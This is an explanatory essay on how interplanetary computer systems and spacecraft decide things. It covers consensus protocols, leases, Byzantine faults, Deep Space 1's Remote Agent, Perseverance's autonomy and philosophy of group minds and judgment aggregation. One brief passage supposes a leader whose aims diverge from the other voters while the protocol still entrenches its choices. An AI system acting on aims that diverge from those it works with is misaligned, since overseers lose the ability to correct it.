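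*Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services* (Gilbert and Lynch, 2002) proved what people now call the CAP theorem, which states that no system can guarantee both consistency and availability when messages between its computers may be lost. A system is consistent here if it responds as though a single computer handled all requests one at a time, and available if every working computer answers every request it receives.

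Suppose somebody on Earth changes the approved site for a landing field while the Sun blocks the signal, and somebody then asks the outpost on Mars for the approved site. If the outpost answers, it gives the old site, so the system is not consistent. If it refuses to answer, the system is not available. Gilbert and Lynch also proved that clocks do not solve this problem. Clocks do let a computer behave consistently as long as messages arrive on time, and give possibly outdated answers only when they don't.

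This leaves plenty that a system can do. When no messages are lost, it can have both properties. The definition of availability also sets no time limit, so an outpost that answers after 45 minutes is still available in the theorem's sense. For Mars, mere slowness is a problem long before messages go missing, and a simpler limit applies. If Earth's answer is to reflect a change just recorded on Mars, a signal must have crossed between the start of recording and the end of answering. The two operations must therefore take at least one crossing between them:

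$$t_{\text{write}} + t_{\text{read}} \geq d$$

A designer can make one of them fast by making the other slow. If Earth has three votes, it can give up-to-date answers immediately, because changes from Mars don't take effect until Earth has stored them.

Gilbert and Lynch also describe a compromise in which sites may give old answers during a blackout but must catch up within a fixed time after contact returns. This suits a weather record but would be risky for the reactor, because the depot might send it to the wrong place before the sites caught up.

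### Two leaders at once

Each term can have only one leader, but a leader that has been replaced may not have received word of it yet. Suppose the leader of term 7 is on Mars when the Sun blocks signals between Mars and Earth. Earth's three voters stop receiving its messages and elect a leader for term 8. For two or three weeks, Earth and Mars each have a computer in the leader role.

With only one vote, the old leader can add entries to its own log but can't commit them. When contact resumes, voters on Earth reject its messages because they carry the lower term number. The old leader then steps down and replaces its uncommitted entries with those from Earth. The log therefore never contains two conflicting decisions.

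The danger is that the old leader can still act without committing an entry. For example, it might tell a ship that the landing field is free when Earth has already promised it to another. It could prevent this by checking with a majority before every answer, as MongoDB's database does for users who require consistent answers, according to *LeaseGuard* (2025). From Mars, each check would take at least 6.2 minutes. Machines outside the vote, such as the depot, can also help if they record the highest term they have seen and refuse orders from earlier terms.

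Leases avoid the repeated checks. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed them for computers that keep local copies of shared files. A leaseholder can rely on its copy for a fixed time, and anyone who wants to change the file has to get the leaseholder's permission or wait until the lease runs out. Similarly, voters can promise a leader not to replace it before a certain time. Until then, the leader can answer questions from its own log. Afterwards it has to stop, even if it never hears that anyone has replaced it.

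Gray and Cheriton favour short leases, and a published summary of their paper *Leases* gives 10 seconds as an example. A 10-second lease sent from Earth would expire long before it reached Mars. A one-day lease would arrive with at least 23 and a half hours left, and Earth could renew it every few hours. But if the leader on Mars failed just after a renewal, Earth might have to wait almost a day before a new leader could safely take over. The clocks on both planets must also run at nearly the same rate, and Earth should wait slightly longer than the lease's term to allow for any difference.

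*LeaseGuard* reports that leases in Raft systems often have bugs and that most Raft systems don't use them. In etcd, a widely used system, miscalculated timeouts allowed outdated answers. LeaseGuard uses the log itself as the lease, which is meant to shorten the interruption when a new leader takes over. Any lease lets a distant site act alone for a limited time, and that right expires without anyone having to send a message.

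### Voters that lie

Paxos and Raft tolerate voters that crash or lose contact, but not voters that send false messages. A corrupted voter might report to the leader that it has stored entry 41, then report to the next candidate that it never received it. If the two majorities shared only this voter, the system could make two conflicting decisions. Engineers call such faults Byzantine, after a story by Lamport and colleagues about Byzantine generals, some of whom are traitors.

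To tolerate *f* liars, a system needs at least 3*f* + 1 voters, as Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Lamport proved in 1980. The reason is a stricter kind of overlap. Since the *f* liars may also stay silent, the system must be able to decide with *n* − *f* votes. Two groups of that size share at least *n* − 2*f* voters, and at least one of these has to be honest, so

$$n - 2f > f \quad\text{and therefore}\quad n \geq 3f + 1$$

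Five computers can tolerate one that sends false messages, but each decision then needs four votes instead of three. In the first placement, Earth's three votes would no longer be enough, so Earth would need the Moon's vote and a decision would take at least 2.6 seconds. In the second placement, every decision would need votes from both Earth and Mars. In the third, Mars would need one more vote, from either Earth or the Moon. In the second and third placements, the computers could not decide anything while Mars was cut off from Earth and the Moon.

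The rule depends on the number of faulty voters, and with AI systems several voters may fail together. If all the voters at a site run the same program, one flaw or one intruder could corrupt them all. Tolerating one fully corrupted site would take at least four sites, and the system has only three, so adding voters on each world would not help. Unforgeable signatures relax the rule if every message arrives within a known time, but the sites would then have to wait out the weeks when the Sun blocks messages.

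### Changes that can arrive in any order

Many records don't need a vote. For example, each outpost can add newly surveyed spots to a list and send its additions to the others. Every site ends up with the same list whatever order the additions arrive in, and receiving one twice doesn't change the list.

Marc Shapiro and colleagues named such records conflict-free replicated data types in 2011. A count of metres drilled can work the same way. Each site keeps three totals, one for each world, and raises only its own. When two sites compare records, they keep the larger number for each world, because totals never fall. If Earth's record lists 120, 40 and 75 metres for Earth, the Moon and Mars, and Mars's record lists 110, 40 and 90, both will end up with 120, 40 and 90, a total of 250 metres.

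According to the CALM theorem, a program can give consistent results without coordination exactly when new information can only add to its conclusions and never overturn them. Joseph Hellerstein conjectured this in 2010, and Tom Ameloot, Frank Neven and Jan Van den Bussche later proved a version of it. For example, no later report can overturn the conclusion that somebody has surveyed a spot, but a claim still in transit could overturn the conclusion that nobody has claimed the reactor.

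According to Wikipedia's *CAP theorem*, Ken Birman and Roy Friedman showed in 1996 that the theorem's trade-off similarly applies only to operations whose order matters.

Designers can sometimes turn an operation that needs a vote into one that doesn't. If the depot holds ten spare drill heads and every site can claim one at any time, the sites might together claim eleven. But a single vote could reserve four for Mars, three for the Moon and three for Earth. Each site could then use its share without asking, and would need another vote only to get more. A system that divides its supplies in advance can make many quick decisions on Mars even if all its votes are on Earth.

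### A vote without a judgement

The voters in Paxos and Raft check term numbers and logs, then store whatever the leader sends without evaluating whether the proposal is good. The leader compared the two outposts' requests for the reactor, so the choice came from its computation. The other voters made the choice binding by storing it, and they would have done the same if the leader had chosen the Moon for a bad reason.

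A federation could use the same protocol but let the Mars voter work out for itself who needs the reactor and ignore proposals it disagrees with. Lamport points out that a voter can ignore any request without making the protocol unsafe, so the system would still never commit two conflicting answers, though it might not commit any. If the voters judge each matter separately, the majority's positions can also contradict one another.

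The committed log could be identical in both cases. An entry that sends the reactor to Mars does not record whether the voters shared one set of aims, struck a bargain or never considered the question. If the leader's aims had come to differ from the other voters', the protocol would still copy the leader's choices to all three worlds and protect them from being overturned.

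## Spacecraft that act between messages from Earth

People on Earth keep authority over a distant spacecraft and give it discretion for the hours or days between their messages. No space agency makes decisions by a vote between planets. NASA has published enough about two missions, Deep Space 1 and the Mars rover Perseverance, to show which choices the craft made and which people had already made for it.

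### Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

Controllers normally send a spacecraft a list of commands with a time for each. In May 1999 NASA tried a program called Remote Agent on Deep Space 1, a probe launched seven months earlier to test 12 new technologies. Remote Agent instead received goals from Earth and worked out the commands on board. The probe was nearly 120 million kilometres away, according to JPL's *Computer Program Assumes Spacecraft Command*, so an answer from Earth took at least 13 minutes.

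Bernard, Dorais and colleagues (2000), in *Remote Agent Experiment*, describe three main parts of Remote Agent. The planner used the probe's goals and current state to search for a schedule of tasks that broke none of its rules, such as not taking pictures while the engine was running. The executive turned each task into commands, sent them and checked that they had worked. The diagnosis system compared sensor readings with a model of the probe's hardware. If they didn't match, it looked for the most likely failure that would explain the readings and suggested a repair. If no repair worked, the executive abandoned the plan, held the probe in a safe state and requested a new plan from the planner.

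Controllers on Earth gave the software only two goals, which were to spend an hour a day working out the probe's orbit and to run the ion engine for at most 12 hours. The planner inferred that the first goal required photographs of asteroids, got suitable targets from the navigation program and scheduled the turns needed to aim the camera. It could also drop low-priority goals it had no time for.

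By planning on board, Remote Agent mainly saved people on Earth working time. The 13 minutes of signal travel hardly mattered, because the probe's slow processor took 50 to 90 minutes to produce each plan, and a fast planner on Earth could have sent one sooner. But the ground team would have needed days to make a new plan, according to Pandu Nayak, one of the managers, in JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999).

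Controllers could choose how much to leave to the software.

| Level | What Earth prepares | What happens on board |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Single commands | The probe obeys without using Remote Agent |
| 2 | A command sequence | The executive runs it |
| 3 | A complete plan | The executive carries it out |
| 4 | A complete plan, sent as goals | The planner checks it first |
| 5 | A plan with gaps | The planner fills the gaps |
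| 6 | Goals | The planner makes the whole plan |

The team had planned to begin with a 12-hour test at level 3. A fault on the probe eleven days before the start left no time for it, so the experiment began at level 6.

At that level, people on Earth could approve the planner but not its individual plans. Smith, Feather and Muscettola (2000), in *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner*, note that people had no opportunity to step in after the planner had finished. A fault could have forced a new plan at any of the 172,800 seconds in the two-day main test. The team identified 25 moments at which the structure of the plan would change and tested 88 starting times around them. They concluded that the planner would fail to find a plan in time from about 0.5 per cent of starting times, and prepared a procedure for that case.

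The team also ran a copy of the planner on Earth to predict what the one in space would do. In flight, the planner backtracked much more often than its copy had the day before, which alarmed them. The two copies turned out to have different files of asteroids to photograph, so they were solving slightly different problems. The plan made in space was correct, but in the repair mission such a mismatch could have led both sites to launch.

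### Simulated faults and a real one

The team couldn't count on anything breaking during the test, so it fed Remote Agent false sensor readings. On 17 May these readings showed the camera's power switch stuck on. The software tried repeatedly to turn the camera off, then made a new plan that allowed for the power the camera would use.

The false reading also kept Remote Agent from switching the camera off. The probe's managers had decided in March that the software should not do this, because they were worried about the effect on the camera's temperature, so the team left the simulated fault in place for the whole two days. People on Earth can restrict a distant site without giving it an order if they control what it observes.

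At 7 a.m. in California on 18 May, the team noticed that Remote Agent had not shut down the engine when it should have. Two of the executive's threads (parts of a program that run side by side) were each waiting for a signal from the other. The programmers had left out a safeguard against this. The error appeared only if the wrong thread happened to get ahead, which had never happened in about 3,000 runs on Earth. The 12-hour limit on thrust gave no protection because the part of Remote Agent that had to enforce it had stopped.

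Controllers determined that the probe was in no danger. They collected data on the problem through the executive, which could handle simple commands, and at 4:10 p.m. they sent a command that halted the experiment, according to SpaceDaily's *Bug In Deep Space Infects HAL* (1999). More than nine hours had passed, very little of it due to the light delay. The command was also unlikely to arrive too late, since a deadlocked program stays as it is.

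*Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) reports that people queried Remote Agent, stopped it and traced the error to the missing safeguard by late afternoon. This account gives the software a smaller role than JPL did when it credited Remote Agent with supplying all the clues to its own failure. The diagnosis system had models of switches, valves and sensors, but not of the executive's code.

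By then the software had met about 70 per cent of its test objectives. Overnight the team wrote a correction and a six-hour test to cover the rest. The probe's managers accepted the new test but refused the correction, because nobody had had time to test it properly. They judged that the error was unlikely to recur within six hours.

On 21 May, Remote Agent handled three simulated faults. It restarted an electronics unit that seemed to have failed, traced a faulty reading to the sensor rather than the device it measured, and compensated for a stuck thruster. A real fault also occurred when a message about the engine's state got lost between two programs on the probe. Remote Agent's estimate of the engine was wrong from then on because its information was out of date, even though that information had only a few metres to travel. Luckily, the error did no harm.

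JPL reported that Remote Agent met all its objectives while controlling the spacecraft for two periods, one of 29 hours and a later one of 6. About nine of the 29 hours came after the team noticed that the executive was stuck. The objectives were abilities to demonstrate, such as replanning after a failure and accepting changed goals from Earth. Meeting them all shows that the software could do each of these things, but is weak evidence of how reliable it would have been on a long mission.

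### What Perseverance chooses

Perseverance has been on Mars since February 2021. For each planning cycle, people on Earth study the latest images, choose the scientific work and draw a route as a chain of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. They also mark keep-out zones and limit how far the rover may tilt and how much its wheels may slip. AutoNav, the rover's onboard navigation software, can find a path between the waypoints. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) gives the distance the rover drove in each mode up to 11 December 2025.

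| Mode | If there is an obstacle on the path | Distance | Share of driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguarded | Follows Earth's path regardless | 9,911 m | 23.4% |
| Guarded | Stops | 257 m | 0.6% |
| Avoid all | Steers round it | 31,857 m | 75.3% |

Maimone and colleagues also write that the rover did over 90 per cent of its driving autonomously, which does not match the 75 per cent in the table. The higher figure probably includes drives on which the software assessed the terrain but did not choose the path. Verma, Maimone and colleagues (2023) are more careful in *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars*, where they write that AutoNav evaluated 88 per cent of the first 17.7 kilometres. The 75 per cent figure is better for finding the part that decides, because it covers only the mode in which the rover picks its own way around rocks. On 19 June 2025, the day of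 its longest drive, the rover drove 403 of 411.7 metres in that mode.

Engineers on Earth can change how much the rover decides for itself. When the rover landed, AutoNav was set to avoid slopes above 16 degrees. This limit made little difference during three years on the crater floor, so it was easy to miss, like the limits on the drill's speed. In the spring of 2024 the ground became steeper and rockier, and for two months the rover could not use AutoNav at all. Engineers then adjusted the limits and some of the software, and the rover later attempted slopes of more than 20 degrees using AutoNav.

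The rover also makes some scientific choices. A program called AEGIS searches the rover's pictures for rocks that fit criteria scientists have set, then aims an instrument at them. An onboard scheduler can start activities early when others finish ahead of time.

Perseverance is also becoming less dependent on Earth to know exactly where it is. In February 2026 it located itself by matching its pictures to a map made from orbit. The processor that does this has faulty memory, so the rover repeats the calculation and accepts the answer only when two runs agree to within about 10 centimetres. Maimone and colleagues expect self-location to allow drives of a kilometre or more from a single plan, which would give people fewer chances to change the route along the way.

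### Two drives planned by a language model

JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes drives of 210 metres on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres two days later. Claude, a generative AI model made by Anthropic, chose the waypoints for both.

The model ran on Earth. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, JPL's engineers gave it data and lessons from years of driving rovers. It used overhead images to plan the route in ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its work, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language. Only the finished commands went to Mars, where AutoNav steered the rover between waypoints.

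Before sending the plan, the engineers ran it through a simulation that checks more than 500,000 variables and made minor changes. For example, pictures taken from the ground, which the model did not have, showed the sand ripples beside one narrow corridor more clearly, so the engineers divided the route there more finely. JPL therefore went slightly too far in claiming that the route needed no input from human planners and that the model used the same imagery they rely on.

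The title of ScienceAlert's *NASA Rover Drove Across Mars Without Human Control For Two Days* is more dramatic than the facts support. Nobody can steer the rover from Earth during any drive, including these, because of the communication delay.

The experiment moved a choice from people on Earth to a program on Earth and did not change how work was divided between Earth and Mars. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the engineers had some real authority as well as formal authority, because they had and used information that the model lacked. According to Anthropic, which has an interest in the result, the engineers estimate that the method will halve their planning time.

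### Orders that arrive late

Controllers on Earth keep their authority over spacecraft mainly through goals with limits, approved command sequences, safe mode and timers. An order can arrive after the situation has changed with any of these methods, but the results differ from one method to another.

Delay affects goals the least. Remote Agent stored new goals until it next made a plan, then checked them against the probe's condition at that moment. If controllers on Earth asked for a picture that the probe no longer had time to take, the planner could leave it out. Delay is a bigger problem for limits, because a new limit of 10 hours' thrust has no effect if the engine has already run for 11.

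Engineers write a command sequence for the situation they know about. When Perseverance drives unguarded, it follows the planned path even if its cameras have since shown a rock there. Engineers can reduce the danger by adding conditions that make the rover stop. In the autumn of 2024, the rover was climbing a hill that was far more slippery than its planners had expected, and many drives ended early because it reached its slip limits. Each stop returned the decision to engineers on Earth, who tried a different side of the hill.

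The conditions can be wrong for the terrain. Later that year the rover crossed ground so featureless that it could not measure its movement from its pictures, and it stopped on two drives. For the next drive, planners switched off the standard rule and required a successful measurement only once every 20 metres. They chose that distance because the rover should be able to free itself even after its wheels have turned enough to cover 20 metres without moving it forward.

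A craft that enters safe mode after a fault stops all but its essential work and waits for instructions. Orders written before the fault may depend on the engine running or the antenna pointing at Earth, so controllers have to find out what state the craft is in before they send anything else. Deep Space 1 entered safe mode on 6 May 1999, while controllers were sending it the Remote Agent files (Rayman, in *Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log*), and took about a week to recover fully.

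A spacecraft that waits for instructions from Earth can miss its chance to act. Bernard and colleagues point out that engineers design the most critical sequences to continue through many faults without entering safe mode, and they give the *Cassini* probe's entry into orbit around Saturn as an example. If *Cassini* had shut down its engine and waited for advice, it would have flown past the planet. Controllers on Earth therefore have to give up their chance to intervene during the most critical sequences.

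Many spacecraft have a timer that restarts whenever a command arrives. If the timer runs out, the craft switches to another receiver in case the current one has failed. In April 1978, controllers neglected to send Voyager 2 a command for a week, so it switched to its backup receiver, which turned out to be faulty. It later returned to the main receiver, which soon failed permanently. The craft then could not receive any commands for another week, until the timer switched it back to the backup.

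A timer on Mars would have to be set for longer than the weeks when the Sun blocks the signal, or it would go off when nothing was wrong. But as with leases, a longer setting means a longer wait after a real failure.

### Where Earth stops deciding

Besides whether a choice can wait for a reply, it matters whether anyone can reverse it afterwards.

| | Earth can reverse it | Nobody can reverse it |
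|---|---|---|
| It can wait | The next day's route | Which rock to drill |
| It cannot wait | Stopping a drill that slips | Where to land |

Operators on Earth choose the rover's route for the next day, because the rover can stand still until their instructions arrive. Even steering around a rock could wait for instructions, as it does in guarded mode. The operators let the rover steer itself around rocks because stopping at each one would be slow, and they could withdraw that permission in the next plan.

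Drilling is permanent but can wait for instructions from Earth, so people choose the rock. In the spring of 2025, with eight sample tubes left, scientists asked for a way to empty a tube in case they later found a better rock. The rover can now dump a sample if it has not sealed the tube, which makes the choice partly reversible.

Some choices can't wait for Earth once the drill is turning. In March 2025 the scientists wanted to grind a patch on an uneven rock, and the operators accepted the risk that the drill's supports would slip. The supports slipped, and the rover stopped at once because the forces had passed a limit set on Earth. Recovering from such a stop often takes a day or more, but people on Earth still decide whether to try again or choose another rock.

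A landing spacecraft can't wait for instructions from Earth, and it can't reverse the landing. As Perseverance descended on 18 February 2021, it compared pictures of the ground with a map on which engineers had marked the hazards, and picked a safe spot within reach. People wrote the program and prepared the map, but that alone doesn't mean they decided where it would land. People also wrote the code that left Deep Space 1's engine running, and nobody had decided on that. People on Earth did decide how Perseverance should compare possible landing spots, much as the top layer of the planet-sized computer set a temperature limit for its modules.

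By the causal test, the choice of landing spot was made on Mars. If the wind had carried the lander elsewhere, it would have picked a different spot without any new message from Earth. The descent took about seven minutes, and the signal took more than eleven to reach Earth. When controllers learned that the rover had reached the atmosphere, it had already been on the ground for about four minutes. Every route they have drawn since has had to start from where it landed.

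## A ship's mind with many bodies: one agent or many

The Perseverance rover depends on the engineers who plan its routes, but is plainly separate from them. The narrator of *Ancillary Justice*, Ann Leckie's 2013 science fiction novel, is harder to divide. It is the warship Justice of Toren, an AI that also controls thousands of human bodies called "ancillaries". Leckie's article *Here's how artificial intelligence might really see the world* describes these bodies as the ship's hands, feet, eyes and ears, although each has a working brain.

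Leckie drew on cases of patients whose surgeons had cut the main link between the two halves of the brain to treat epilepsy. If only the right half sees a picture of a teacup, the left hand may pick out a teaspoon. The left half, which usually controls speech, has no information about the teacup, so the patient may claim to have wanted a closer look at the spoon's handle. If cutting communication can make one brain behave rather like two people, Leckie wondered, might linking several brains make it hard to tell where one person ends and another begins? Her novels also have a ruler whose many bodies come into conflict with one another, but the ship is the simpler case.

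### Aleph and its two hundred robots

Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2023), in *Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons*, turn the warship into a thought experiment about what they call an ancillary mind. A computer named Aleph orbits a planet and is in constant satellite contact with 200 humanoid robots on the surface, organized in ten platoons of twenty. They assume that computers can think and be conscious much as people can, and that this depends on how a system processes information.

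If the robots only relay pictures and sound, and Aleph does all the thinking, there is presumably one mind with many eyes and ears. If the robots do all the thinking and Aleph only passes on messages, there are 200 minds. If Aleph thinks too, but the links carry so little that the recipient has to interpret each message before using it, there are 201. If the links are so fast and rich that it hardly matters where the thinking happens, there is one mind again. Schwitzgebel and Nelson are interested in the cases between the last two.

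Suppose one platoon looks at a field of flowers. Sixteen robots judge that half the flowers are blue, and four judge that 70 per cent are. Aleph could adopt the majority's figure, take a weighted average (54 per cent), or give each figure a probability. It then sends its answer to all 200 robots. The four that disagreed may give up their own figure or settle on something in between. The other nine platoons have never seen the field, so they learn something new.

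Robot A1 and Aleph can also both contribute to an action. Suppose A1 forms a plan to pick Flower 1, with a strength of 3.4, just as a plan to pick Flower 2 arrives from Aleph with a strength of 2.6. The robot follows the stronger plan, regardless of its source. In a more complicated version, A1 and Aleph each rank four flowers, and the robot picks one that both ranked second.

Each robot can do some things alone, such as opening a sample jar or briefly remembering where a swaying flower was, but it needs Aleph's guidance for harder skills. Robots may also keep notes in a cabin or on one another's bodies, and Aleph may not be able to tell whether a memory came from one of these notes or from a robot's own processor.

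### Neither one person nor 201

The argument that the number of minds can be indefinite starts with 201 separate minds and adds connections between them one bit at a time until there is clearly a single mind. It would be surprising if one particular bit turned 201 minds into one, so some systems along the way are neither definitely one mind nor definitely 201. Schwitzgebel and Nelson extend this to persons because, for beings this sophisticated, the number of persons generally equals the number of minds. Such a system would definitely contain at least one person, but the number of persons would be indefinite.

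This would affect how we treat it. It would be unclear how many people had died if somebody destroyed the whole system, or whether A3 alone had to keep a promise it made. If A3 jumped into a volcano on Aleph's instructions, this might be a person obeying an order to die, or something more like a person giving up a limb. Even asking a robot what it sees could, for Aleph, fall somewhere between talking to another person and examining its own thoughts.

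The argument assumes that connections are what make something a single mind, and that they come in degrees. Anyone who counts persons by counting bodies will count 201 persons, however Aleph wires the robots together. Schwitzgebel and Nelson mention this view but set it aside because they are asking about persons as thinking things.

### Two ways to keep the count exact

The number of persons might change suddenly even if the connections grow gradually, just as water cools with little visible change until it freezes at 0 °C. Perhaps perception, memory and action would follow the pattern of 201 persons until one more connection changed the whole system to another pattern. Schwitzgebel and Nelson call this the Phase Transition View. They accept that it could be true of some systems, but see no reason why it should hold for every possible design, or why the jump should always come exactly where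 many persons become one.

To keep every count of agents exact, defenders would have to show that no system can change gradually between one agent and many. Networks do sometimes change abruptly. In 1960 Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi showed that linking points at random produces a single large cluster once the points average more than one link each. With only 201 points, however, the cluster grows gradually as links are added.

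The other view, Discrete Phenomenal Realism, holds that subjects of experience always come in whole numbers. On this view, either there is something it is like to be robot A1 or there is not. One system could then have 201 streams of experience while an almost identical system has only one. Nobody inside would notice or report the change from one to the other, because the two systems would process information in nearly the same way.

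Overlapping minds make subjects harder to count. Suppose 200 robots share a box of processors that produces 999,999 experiences for each of them, and each robot also has one private experience, a faint shape at the edge of its vision. Then a switch turns off all the private experiences. If this leaves one subject, a barely noticeable shape made the difference between one subject and 200. If it leaves 200, they all have exactly the same experiences from the same processors, and it is hard to say what makes them 200 subjects rather than one.

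A defender can accept the sharp line, because it could exist even if nobody can find it. People who think that experience is something beyond information processing also have less reason to expect a change in the number of subjects to show in behaviour. The argument is therefore strongest against people who already believe that minds depend on how a system works.

### Counting bundles of experience

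Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn't Always Be a Determinate Whole Number*, defend the same conclusion about conscious subjects, which they define more narrowly than persons. A conscious subject, in their sense, is a bundle of experiences that occur together, such as the warmth of tea and the taste of cake in a single moment. They chose this definition because it is the one under which people feel most strongly that the count must be a whole number.

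As two brains slowly merge, the number of subjects may stay the same throughout, be zero throughout, change suddenly or change gradually. Some panpsychists, who believe that consciousness is everywhere, can say the number stays the same, and people who deny that consciousness exists can say it is always zero. Everyone else has to choose between a sudden change and a gradual one. Integrated information theory, a well-known theory of consciousness, implies a sudden change because its mathematics always yields a whole number of subjects. Schwitzgebel and Nelson reject the resulting sharp lines as implausible.

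They also describe two alien brains that share a little tissue. Each has a million experiences of its own, and they share only one, the faint sound of a distant motor. These are plausibly two subjects. In the reverse case, the aliens share a million experiences, but only one side experiences a green dot and only the other a red dot. This is plausibly one subject that is very slightly disunified. If the first pair slowly grew into the second, neither description would fit partway through. Averaging would not help with such cases. Calling Aleph and its robots 101 subjects would wrongly suggest a crowd of 101 ordinary people.

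Many people find it impossible to imagine a subject whose experience is not unified. Schwitzgebel and Nelson reply that the demand to imagine one is contradictory, because we would have to imagine something that is not unified as one unified experience. Their reply removes an objection, but it does not show that such subjects could exist.

### Persons and decisions

An experimenter can work out who decides without counting persons. In the flower contest, A1's plan won because its strength was 3.4 and Aleph's was 2.6. If the experimenter lowered the strength of A1's plan to 2, the robot would pick Flower 2 instead. The result would be the same whether there were one person, 201 or no definite number, and whether or not a court recognised any of them as a legal person.

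A system may also make decisions as one agent without being conscious. List (2015), in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, defines an agent by how it functions, so a suitably organised firm can be an agent, but the shoppers who happen to be in a supermarket are not. List also allows that a group such as the FBI can be aware of a fact, meaning that it holds the information and can use and report it. But he tentatively argues, based on integrated information theory, that such a group has no conscious experience of its own.

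### An agent as large as its deliberation

The philosopher Carol Rovane also separates agency from consciousness. In *The Bounds of Agency* (Rovane, 1997), she argues that an agent exists wherever there is a commitment to overall rational unity. In *Group Agency and Individualism* (Rovane, 2014), she explains this as a commitment to work out what would be best given everything one thinks, which involves removing contradictions, setting priorities and drawing out what one's thoughts imply together. Agents often fail at this, but they count as agents because they accept it as the standard for criticising what they do.

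Such an agent can be larger or smaller than a human being. Rovane describes her own philosophy department deciding what to require of doctoral students. She wanted to require only a dissertation. Her colleagues raised reasons for and against language exams, logic courses and many other requirements, and she helped weigh these reasons, although she would have ignored most of them if the choice had been hers. In her view, that part of her thinking literally belonged to the department rather than to her. She also allows for agents smaller than a human being. For example, a student from a traditional immigrant home who attends an elite New York school may deliberate from one point of view at home and from another at school.

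On this account, we can count the agents in the ancillary system by finding out which reasons are weighed together. If the robots send Aleph their reasons, and Aleph and the robots all act on the balance of everyone's reasons, there is one agent with 201 bodies. If each robot first reaches its own conclusion from its own reasons and then bargains with Aleph over what to do, there are many agents.

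One objection is that smaller agents must exist before they can form a group agent. Rovane could resign from her department, and some scientists left the Manhattan Project out of conscience. A person who can weigh whether to leave a group seems to be a separate agent already. Rovane answers that people are born with only a capacity to deliberate. A point of view forms when someone starts to treat certain reasons as things to consider together, which can happen within one person or across several. She adds that when members withdraw, the group agent often continues to behave badly without them.

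Her answer explains how a group agent could arise, but it does less to show that the members stop being agents of their own, since they can still leave. This objection is weaker for machines, because a designer could build robots that weigh only the reasons they share with Aleph. Such a robot would have no point of view of its own from which to decide to leave.

### Three sites vote on a threat

Rovane's department weighed its reasons together. Many groups vote instead, and their collective judgments can then be inconsistent even when each member's judgments are consistent. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had already noticed it in courts with several judges.

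Suppose telescopes detect an asteroid that may hit the Moon outpost. The hub and both outposts agree that the system should send all its spare craft to deflect the asteroid if and only if the threat is real and the craft can stop it. Each site has one vote on each question.

| Site | The threat is real | We can stop it | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Moon | Yes | No | No |
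| Mars | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every row except the last is consistent. In the last row, the majority holds that the threat is real and that the system can stop it, but votes against acting, even though all three sites agree that the system should act when both are true.

List and Pettit prove that the fault extends beyond majority voting, because no rule can meet all six of their conditions. They require the rule to accept any consistent opinions the members may have, give every member equal weight and treat every proposition in the same way. It must also take a position on every question, never contradict itself and accept whatever follows from its positions.

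The table is enough to prove it for three sites. If all members and all propositions count equally, only the number of votes for a proposition can determine whether the system accepts it. "The threat is real", "we can stop it" and "these are not both true" have two votes each, so the system has to accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, it has to reject all three, because it must take a position on everything. It would then hold that the first two are both true while rejecting each of them.

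### What each repair takes from the members

The sites could keep talking until they can be placed in an order where, on every question, the "yes" votes are all at one end. This would happen if Mars came to doubt that the craft could deflect the asteroid. The order, from most to least inclined to act, would be Earth, the Moon, Mars. The majority would then agree with the Moon, the site in the middle, that the threat is real, that nobody can stop it and that the system should not act. List proved in 2001 that majority voting is always consistent for an odd number of members who can be ordered this way. But the members can then no longer hold just any consistent combination of views, and talking won't necessarily produce such an order.

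Alternatively, one site's judgements could count as the system's. If that site is Earth, the system acts, and the other two sites no longer have an equal vote. A milder rule would let Earth decide only when the votes conflict.

The sites could also vote on the two premises and let the conclusion follow. The system then acts even though two of the three sites voted against acting, so the sites lose control over the decision itself. This rule also rewards dishonesty. If the Moon believes the threat is real but wants to prevent the launch, it can vote that the threat is not real, and the premise will fail by two votes to one. The sites may not even agree about which questions are the premises. A site that is sure the system should not act may take that as a reason to doubt that the system can stop the asteroid.

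A fourth repair is to accept only what a large majority supports. For *k* questions, the system stays consistent if it requires a share of the votes greater than

$$\frac{k-1}{k}$$

With three questions, a proposition needs more than two thirds of the votes. Since there are three sites, all of them must agree, which in effect gives every site a veto. None of the three propositions gets enough votes, so the system has no opinion about any of them. This may be harmless for a slow matter, but the asteroid keeps approaching while the sites have no opinion about it, so the effect is the same as deciding not to act.

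List and Pettit mention two more ways out. The group could live with an open contradiction, or it could stop drawing conclusions from what it accepts. Either way, members would keep their full influence on each question, but the answers would be of little use for deciding what to do.

The trouble can also build up over time. List and Pettit give the example of a party that promises lower taxes in January and more defence spending in June, then has to decide in September whether to cut spending elsewhere. The protocols that keep a log identical on three worlds would not catch a clash among these decisions, because they do not check whether entries are consistent with each other.

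If the system treats earlier votes as fixed, the order of the votes determines the outcome. If the sites first agree that the threat is real and that they can stop it, the system has to act. If they first agree that the threat is real and that they will not act, they must conclude that they cannot stop it. If they first agree that they can stop it and that they will not act, they must conclude that there is no threat. When the elected leader is on Earth, the system can settle a question raised there before one raised at the same moment on Mars arrives, so the leader's location can determine which of these outcomes the system reaches.

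### Sharing reasons instead of votes

Rovane thinks List and Pettit are wrong to start from people's votes. People who vote the same way often do so for different reasons, so she does not expect their votes on different questions to fit together. She prefers the method that Robert Oppenheimer, scientific director of the Manhattan Project, urged on his teams. He told the scientists to bring their findings to meetings and work out together what the findings meant, rather than arrive with conclusions to defend.

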